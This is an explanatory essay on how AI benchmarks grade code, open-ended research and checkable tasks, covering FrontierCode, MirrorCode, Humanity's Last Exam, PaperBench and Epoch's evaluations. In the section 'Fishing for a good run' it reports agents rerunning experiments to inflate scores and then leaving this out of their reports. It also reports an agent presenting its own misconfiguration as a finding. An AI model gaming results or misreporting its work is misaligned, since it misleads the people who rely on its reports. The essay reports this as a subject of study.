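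Running the agent's tests on the old code is a good way to see whether they detect the bug. A new test on 1900 fails on the faulty leap-year function, so it detects the bug. A test on 2023 passes both before and after the repair, so it doesn't test the repair. Adapting the tests should prevent many of the false rejections that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would stop the merge, such as a bug. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. For example, if the blockers carry 70 points, readability 20 and type safety 10, a change that meets everything except readability scores 80.

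#### A fault that no test would find

One task asks the agent to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. Warnings must always go to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. In simplified form, the maintainer wants a two-line warning to look like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this:

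```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is standard error in C++, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second line will still go to standard error. The maintainer made this a blocker, and Lu and colleagues use it as an example of a fault that can go unnoticed in working code.

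It is a real weakness, but the zero seems harsh. The instructions said that warnings always go to standard error, so the model's assumption was correct at the time. Another maintainer might have merged the change and mentioned the problem in a comment, or asked for a one-minute fix. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their projects had already merged, which shows how much such decisions vary. FrontierCode applies the same criteria to every model, so the comparison is fair, but the criteria depend on what one maintainer considered essential.

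Cognition tries to catch bad criteria before it uses them. Each task's author looks for a wrong solution that a lazy programmer might write and that still passes, then writes a valid solution, different from the expected one, to see whether it fails. Devin also looks for loopholes. The author must also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

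Lu and colleagues report that this reduced errors by 81%, but they describe the figure in one place as the drop in false acceptances compared with SWE-bench Pro and elsewhere as the drop in all misclassifications. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

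### FrontierCode 2.0

The second edition came out in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it has 43% more blockers and draws on 55% more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets requirements that the instructions leave out but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. This is reasonable to ask for, but it can conflict with the rule that an agent should change only what is necessary, so someone has to decide which related fixes the request covers.

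In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first edition. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged versions, including one security hole that it reported to the maintainers. FrontierCode may therefore hold models to a higher standard than maintainers usually apply.

The new edition separates models much more clearly:

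| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

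Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had used FrontierCode 1.1 to promote the company's own model. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new edition, which would be surprising if the benchmark were rigged in its favour. There is also little sign that Cognition had tuned the model to the old tasks. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old edition and 6.2 on the new one.

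In November Anthropic reported a new best score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score is the average mark across all attempts, including the zeros, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Since no attempt can earn more than 100%, at least 49.1% of the attempts must have cleared every blocker. The true share is probably higher, because some of the attempts that cleared them will have lost marks for style.

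The effort setting also matters when comparing scores. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Fable 5.2 earned its 49.1% at the second-highest effort level, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. More effort does not always help, since Fable 5.2 scored lower at the highest level, where it cost $44.70 per task, than one level down. At a lower level it cost $6.72 and nearly matched the best score of Opus 5.5, which cost $12.82.

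### Copying a whole program

Another benchmark, MirrorCode, addresses a different weakness of tests, which is that they rarely describe everything a program should do. It does not assess code quality. Epoch AI developed it with METR, which also funded the work. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not open. If the task is to rebuild a calendar program, the model can run the original for February 1900 and see how many days it prints.

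The original program thus serves as the specification, and it defines the correct output for every input. Epoch AI explains that each of the 25 target programs comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the copy's output must match the original's exactly. The model never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original, so the copy can't secretly call it. Epoch also told agents outright to cheat, and none succeeded.

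This makes very large tasks possible, because nobody has to write a detailed specification or read the result. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, one attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same work.

Claude Opus 4.7 led the launch results in mid-2026 with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses different limits, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

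Exact comparison also introduces errors. A copy has to pass every test to count as a solution, so one that fails a single test is treated the same as one that doesn't work at all. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 out of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual command for editing dates. Epoch describes the task as solved in its main text but admits in a footnote that, strictly speaking, it wasn't.

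The copy must also reproduce the original's mistakes. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because Microsoft wanted it to be compatible with an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, which did the same. A model that rebuilt Excel for MirrorCode and corrected the calendar would fail. That result is right if the aim is a perfect replacement, but most users don't mean an exact copy when they call a program good.

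Contamination is another risk, since most of the targets are open-source programs whose code the models have probably seen in training. Epoch checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they did seem to have memorized. Memorization therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have helped with some.

MirrorCode also doesn't score how easy the code is for people to work with. A model could write all of gotree in a single file with meaningless variable names and still get full marks, but a maintainer who had to fix a bug in it would probably want to rewrite it from scratch.

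## How can open-ended research be graded?

Part of a researcher's job is working out what to ask, whereas a maintainer reviewing a repair to a leap-year function already knows what the function is supposed to do. If a city wants to know why fewer people are riding its buses, an analyst could look into fares, unreliable routes, new cycle lanes or the number of people working from home. Choosing well among these may matter more than any calculation that follows.

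Two good analysts could also write different reports. One might show that most of the lost passengers used three suburban routes, and the other that most were commuters who now stay home on Fridays. Both could be right, but a grader whose answer key contained only one of these findings would mark the other wrong.

Testing a conclusion takes time. If an analyst blames unreliable routes for a fall in bus ridership, the city can run more buses and see whether passengers come back, but that takes months, and a change in petrol prices may also affect ridership in the meantime. The value of a single research step can take even longer to become clear. An afternoon spent inspecting ticket machines looks wasted until the analyst finds that a third of them stopped counting in March. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900.

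Benchmark makers usually want a score within days, so they grade a proxy for good research. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to searching under a streetlight, because tests that must run quickly and automatically can include only "clean" tasks with definite endings. Its example is GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is weak evidence against the benchmark, because businesses take time to adopt new tools, but it suggests that realistic-looking tasks can leave out much of a job.

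### Exams written by experts

The simplest substitute for grading open-ended research is an exam. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* describes one question about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and another about closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew, based on the latest scholarship on its pronunciation.

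Leading models were already scoring over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was therefore designed to be the last broad, closed-ended academic benchmark. Every question is multiple-choice or has a short answer, so marking takes little work.

The answers were unreliable in at least two subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It used one of its own agents, Crow, together with independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). About 29% of the official answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research, around half had support in the literature, and the remaining fifth or so depended on how the reader interpreted the question.

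Hasty reviewing partly explains the wrong answers. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's selection process probably made the problem worse. It admitted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter almost automatically because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

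To illustrate this effect, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers. The models solve 800 of the 950 sound questions, so the organisers discard those and keep the other 150, along with all 50 faulty ones. This filtering alone raises the error rate from 5% to 25%. Better models would raise it further. If they solved 900 of the sound questions, half of the remaining 100 questions would be faulty.

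HLE's creators later ran their own expert review and found a lower disagreement rate, 18% on a subset focused on health. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer, so part of the gap between the two audits may come from how each combined the experts' opinions.

Whichever figure is closer to the truth, it limits what a high score can mean. If 29% of the reference answers in chemistry are wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score about 71%, and a model that scored 80% would have to match some of the wrong answers. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of questions that it vetted.

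Even a correct answer can go out of date. The Hebrew question depends on the "latest scholarship", which may change after the answer key is written. As with FrontierMath, someone else has also already chosen the questions for the AI.

### A number to improve

A computer can measure the results of some research, such as how fast a program runs or how accurately a model predicts house prices. A benchmark can set a target for such a result and let the AI agent choose the method. OpenAI's MLE-bench, from 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The benchmark compares an agent's results with those of the human competitors. In the original tests, the best agent did well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions.

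METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, attempted by both AI agents and human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those results are two years old and are a poor guide to current models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

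Both benchmarks come with a set target and a scoring program, so most of the work is engineering. Epoch's InnovationEval is meant to cover a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first task, which was to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Owen and Bye measured success against a real paper that the models had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

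Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, about what one specialised chip provides in four months, to improve on a strong existing method. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next, all without internet access.

Neither method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and left out the gains from those repeats, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

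#### Fishing for a good run

Training a model involves some randomness, so two identical runs give slightly different scores. Both agents took advantage of this by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the good results. Suppose a change has no effect on the average score, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A single run is equally likely to make the change look helpful or harmful. But the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of twenty nearly 1.9.

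The agents' working notes showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its final report, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol left them out of its report completely. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

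Both reports also described their methods at length, as if they were new and useful, and barely mentioned earlier work. A reader would have had to go through the experiments to learn that the methods did little. The target was measurable, but the score was informative only after people had read the transcripts, and a measurable target was supposed to make that laborious reading unnecessary.

#### When the models have read the paper

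While Epoch was preparing the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the method, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

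Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks. This seems right, and contamination was useful in showing it. But contamination also meant that the test stopped measuring invention within months. Epoch would need a new paper for each generation of models, and scores based on different papers would be hard to compare.

The comparison is also demanding because SDPO is a published success, and projects that use up their computing time and find nothing are rarely published. A fairer human baseline would give several researchers the same starting code and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, much as RE-Bench did on shorter tasks. Some of them would presumably fail too. InnovationEval shows that its two agents did not produce an invention comparable to SDPO, but a test with two agents and one paper can't show how far they are behind a typical researcher.

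### Rubrics and model judges

A third approach breaks a piece of research into small parts and grades each one. *PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can replicate 20 AI papers from a leading conference. For each paper, the agent reads it, writes its own code and submits a program meant to reproduce the results.

The papers' own authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 criteria in total, or about 400 per paper. Each rubric is a tree. The broad goals at the top split into narrower ones until each criterion is small enough for a yes-or-no verdict. This is a much smaller tree of the same kind:

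| Part of the paper | Weight | Criteria met | Score for the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the method | 1 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The main experiment runs | 1 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The results match the paper's | 2 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The total is (1 × 50% + 1 × 100% + 2 × 0%) ÷ 4, or 37.5%, even though the submission reproduces none of the results. Partial credit is sensible for measuring progress on a long task, because pass-or-fail marking would give almost everybody zero. But reading the score as "37.5% of a replication" would be a mistake, because an attempt that reproduces nothing is of little use to a scientist.

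In 2025 the best model averaged 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. The models tested are now long out of date, but the human score is still useful because it shows that even specialists didn't get near 100% in that time.

Grading one PaperBench submission by hand took an expert tens of hours in early trials. At 20 hours each, grading one attempt at all 20 papers would take ten working weeks. PaperBench therefore uses an AI model as the judge, and it includes a second benchmark, JudgeEval, that compares judges' grades with those of human graders. The best judge, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 falls when a judge wrongly gives or wrongly withholds marks, and a judge that made no mistakes would score 1.

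The effect of such mistakes on the total score depends on their direction. Suppose a judge gets 15% of 400 equally weighted criteria wrong. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely to be too generous or too strict, they mostly cancel out, and the total will usually be within about four points of the right score. If they all favour the submission, the total will be 15 points too high. The judge's agreement rate is 85% in both cases, so benchmark makers should also report how often the judge is too generous and how often it is too strict.

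#### From replication to research questions

PaperBench tasks repeat work that somebody has already done, while the problems in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI benchmark, resemble parts of a scientist's current work. FrontierScience has two tracks covering physics, chemistry and biology, and 160 of its several hundred questions have been published. Olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the questions for one track, in the style of the international science olympiads. Scientists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote the questions for the other, the research track.

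Olympiad answers are short enough to compare with a key. The research questions are open-ended, so each has a ten-point rubric that covers the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. A model judge grades the response, which needs at least seven points to count as correct.

GPT-5.2 scored highest in the first tests, with 77% on the olympiad track and 25% on the research track. This fits the idea that models do worse on open-ended work, but the tracks also differ in difficulty and grading method. A response that scores six out of ten counts as a failure, so the 25% could exclude many partly successful responses. Separating these causes would require grading the same questions both ways, as the Open Proof Corpus did for mathematics.

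### What a rubric gains and loses

The main argument for rubrics is that they make judgement repeatable. Two people asked whether the bus report is good may disagree because one cares about the statistics and the other about the recommendations, but they will nearly always agree on whether it compares passenger numbers route by route. A rubric also shows where a report lost marks, and it lets a model judge answer a series of small questions, which is easier than assessing a long report all at once.

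But graders using a rubric can reward only what its author thought to list. Suppose the city marks the bus reports on whether they compare the routes, consider at least three explanations and estimate the cost of a remedy. One analyst does all this competently with the faulty ticket data and gets full marks. Another discovers that the ticket machines had stopped counting, shows that passenger numbers never fell, and leaves out the rest because there is no decline to explain or remedy. The second report is much more valuable but fails almost every criterion.

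Something similar happened when Epoch tested AI agents on research tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Under a rubric with marks for running the experiment, reporting a failure rate and drawing a conclusion, it might have earned all three, but the human graders saw that the set-up was at fault.

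One remedy is to fail any work that has certain faults, as FrontierCode does with its blockers, but this works only for faults the rubric writer can foresee. Another is to include a general criterion, such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence", and trust the grader to apply it. This covers far more faults, but it brings back much of the disagreement that the rubric was meant to remove. *PaperBench* describes the same trade-off, saying that a rubric can be less detailed when the judge is more reliable.

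Rubrics are better suited to grading replications of published work than new research. Once a paper is published, its author can list which experiments mattered and what they showed. When a question is still open, whoever writes the rubric has to guess what a good investigation would look like. An agent that finds a better approach may then lose marks because the rubric expected a different one.

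### Epoch grades its own work

Epoch took the most direct approach by giving AI models its own work and having people judge the results by the standards they apply to staff. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, ran the first, informal trial in February 2026, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks. None of the results was good enough to use.

The most instructive example was an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had the survey data and could look at earlier articles for style. Its draft seemed acceptable at first glance, but it left out some survey questions and gave explanations for the results that the data didn't support. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho eventually thought it would be easier to start again. Each error was small, so marking the draft sentence by sentence might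 have produced a fairly high score.

Epoch turned the idea into a regular evaluation in October. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, and on average their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee.

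A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to that point, because it may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have sent back or discarded every one of the results if a member of staff had submitted it. Somebody would still have to find and fix each mistake, which can take longer than doing the work from scratch.

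The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one.

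#### The November results

Newer models came out within weeks, and Epoch tested again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. According to Epoch AI, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index earlier in the month.

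The 17-point gap is striking because the two models look equal on benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model had improved by 17 points since October, while OpenAI's had not improved. But with so few tasks, a couple of unusually good or bad attempts could account for much of the gap, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that both models fell short.

Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. These are mostly failures of judgement, and a model can make them even when it carries out every step of an analysis correctly, for example by presenting a minor result as the main finding.

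The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a serious problem if models also judge research, but it matters less if they only produce it, because a human editor could overrule them. The preference may also help explain why the models settled for first attempts, since they would have no reason to revise a draft they already thought was better than the professional version.

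#### How far the result reaches

The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects the choice of tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks as models master them, only tasks that models can't yet do will remain, and the result will stay much the same. Reporting how many tasks it has retired would give a better picture of progress.

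The test is also harder than the job because, as in METR's study of code changes, the model gets only one attempt and no comments. Ho's trial suggests that comments didn't help much in February, but models have improved a lot since then.

Epoch's staff judge the work by their own standard. They know exactly what they want from a chart or a research plan, so their verdicts are well informed, but another institute might accept a report that Epoch would send back.

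### How often do experts agree?

When a model judge disagrees with an expert, either might be wrong. To tell how good the judge is, benchmark makers need to know how often two experts would agree.

One of the best experiments on this is a few years old. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 882 of the papers it received to two separate committees. They reached different decisions on 23% of them. That sounds like fairly good agreement, but the conference accepts only about a quarter of its papers. If each committee had accepted a quarter of them by drawing lots, they would have disagreed about 37% of the time:

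2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

Despite reading carefully, the committees disagreed more than half as often as they would have by chance. They agreed much more about which papers were bad than about which were good. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also shows plenty of disagreement, even on narrower judgements. HLE's expert reviewers disagreed about exam answers, First Proof's referees about proofs, and the maintainers in METR's study about code changes. These all have clearer standards than a research paper, so experts are unlikely to agree more about research.

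Two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, so a model judge that matched one committee 77% of the time would be doing as well as the other committee. To reach 95%, it would have to predict decisions that one committee made by chance. But a judge that rejected every paper without reading it would match a committee about 75% of the time. Raw agreement therefore barely distinguishes expert review from automatic rejection, and a useful comparison has to correct for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

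PaperBench's 0.83 should also be compared with the agreement between two experts who mark the same submissions with the same rubric. It would be excellent if the experts typically reached 0.80, and less impressive if they reached 0.95. The NeurIPS figure is too lenient a baseline for PaperBench, because most of the criteria are narrow and experts probably agree on them more often than on whether to publish a paper.

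An AI judge can match the human level of agreement and still be unreliable if its mistakes are all biased in the same direction. Human reviewers are biased too, but in different ways, so a panel can partly balance their biases, whereas a thousand verdicts from one model share the same bias. Epoch's finding about self-preference suggests testing the judge on pairs of reports where experts clearly prefer the human-written one, with authorship hidden, and counting how often it picks the AI-written one. A judge that agrees with experts on most reports can still fail this test, which covers the reports where its accuracy matters most to a benchmark.

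## Does skill on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most published scores come from work that a program can check. These scores may not show how well a model does other work. Developers can train models with the same kinds of checking program that score the benchmarks, so a model may have had far more practice at checkable tasks than at others.

### The verifier's law

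In July 2025 Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the verifier's law. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He thinks a neural network learns most when it can make many attempts and get a clear signal about each one.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. Here is how they apply to a mathematics problem with an answer key and to the report on why fewer people ride a city's buses:

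| Condition | Mathematics problem with an answer key | Report on bus ridership |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Experts may want different things from it |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Reading takes hours, and testing the advice takes months |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only as many as there are experts to read them |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Mostly, though a lucky guess can pass | Two experts may reach different verdicts |
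| It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem | No, an answer is right or wrong | Partly, since some reports are clearly better |

Benchmark designers can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or writing unit tests for code. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, but with an answer key the check is immediate.

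Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving the best. One of its tasks, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size, meets all five conditions. It hardly matters whether AlphaEvolve's skill at this task carries over to other work, because the packing is valuable in itself. Carryover matters much more for a general-purpose model, because people will use it for work that nobody scored during its training.

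Similarly, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do, because it determines how far a model can practise. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that the model must be able to start again and make many attempts. Planning a city's bus timetable doesn't meet this condition, because the city can't rerun last year with a different timetable.

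As evidence for his law, Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet these conditions would struggle to become popular. We therefore have no comparable group of popular but hard-to-check benchmarks, and without one, we can't tell from this record whether AI solved the benchmarks because they were easy to check.

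Easy checking alone also doesn't ensure that a model can do a task. Lean can check a proof of any of the Erdős conjectures in Epoch's benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra failed to settle most of them. If a verifier rejects every attempt, its verdicts give the model no information about which came closest.

### How a checking program trains a model

A language model first learns mainly by imitation, predicting the next token in text written largely by people. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers then turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a well-known early example, R1, in January 2025.

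When the reward comes from a checking program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One common version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem, such as factoring 8,051, and writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each final answer. Suppose two attempts end with 83 × 97 and get 1 point, while the other six get 0.
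3. The training software compares each attempt with the average, which is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above it and the failures are 0.25 below.
4. The software slightly adjusts the model so that the words in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.
5. The process repeats with other problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to factor a number. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so if an attempt succeeds through a lucky guess, the model becomes more likely to guess again. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too hard nor too easy for it.

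The checker depends on the field. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists algebra software and proof checkers for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games. It says the method can fail only when a wrong solution passes the check. This is a serious problem for code, where wrong patches have passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

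The tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on. A developer who wants a higher score on FrontierMath can commission thousands of similar problems with answers and train on them, without cheating or having access to the benchmark's own problems. Doing the same for research reports costs more, so scores on checkable tasks may rise faster than ability at other work. Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", with much greater ability at verifiable tasks.

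### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which suggests that practice helps with more than the tasks practised. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

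The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this pattern to put models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) because most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, which makes it hard to compare models from different periods. By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

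expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

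For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

#### One ability or many?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single weighted average of the benchmarks behind the index accounts for about half the variation in scores. The post describes two possible reasons for this. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

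Benchmark scores look much the same whether a model's skills come from one general ability or from separate training on each skill, but the difference is important for work that is hard to check. If the ability is general, training on mathematics should also make a model a better researcher. Otherwise, developers would have to train research skills separately, without an easy way to score them.

A second, weaker pattern in the post is slight evidence for the contingent world. Some models were good at acting through tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five clearest examples were all Claude models. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that strength in one area doesn't automatically bring equal strength in others.

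#### Why the correlations can mislead

Newer models generally do better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks that cover several years of models will tend to correlate, even if skill at one doesn't carry over to the other. Epoch AI points out that one benchmark in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. The correlation may be much weaker among recent models alone.

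Skills that occur together in AI models also may not occur together in people. Most people find ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

The growth of the index is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. We would expect this difference if training with verifiable rewards works well on benchmarks. But this was not a controlled experiment, and developers may have changed much else about the models at the same time.

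The biggest limitation is the choice of benchmarks. The index can use only scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, which rate models by comparing them with one another. Nearly all the evidence for a general ability therefore comes from tasks that somebody has made easy to score. Even strong correlations among these tasks can't show how well a model does work the benchmarks don't cover. Even the two models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's employee standard when Hong tested them on Epoch's own work.

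### Mathematics and coding can diverge

Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared GPT-6 Astra, which had a general score of 166, with Claude Fable 5.1, which had 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but its software engineering score was 164, below Fable 5.1's 167.

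A three-point gap is noticeable but not huge. On a coding benchmark where Fable 5.1 scored 50%, the formula would predict about 44% for GPT-6 Astra if the benchmark's slope were the same as WeirdML's, and about 35% if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's.

The ranking also depends on the tests. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, gave it the same score as Fable 5.1 on a test of coding agents.

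Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better on coding benchmarks than their general scores would suggest, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within one point of their general scores. This may be because Anthropic put more effort into mathematics.

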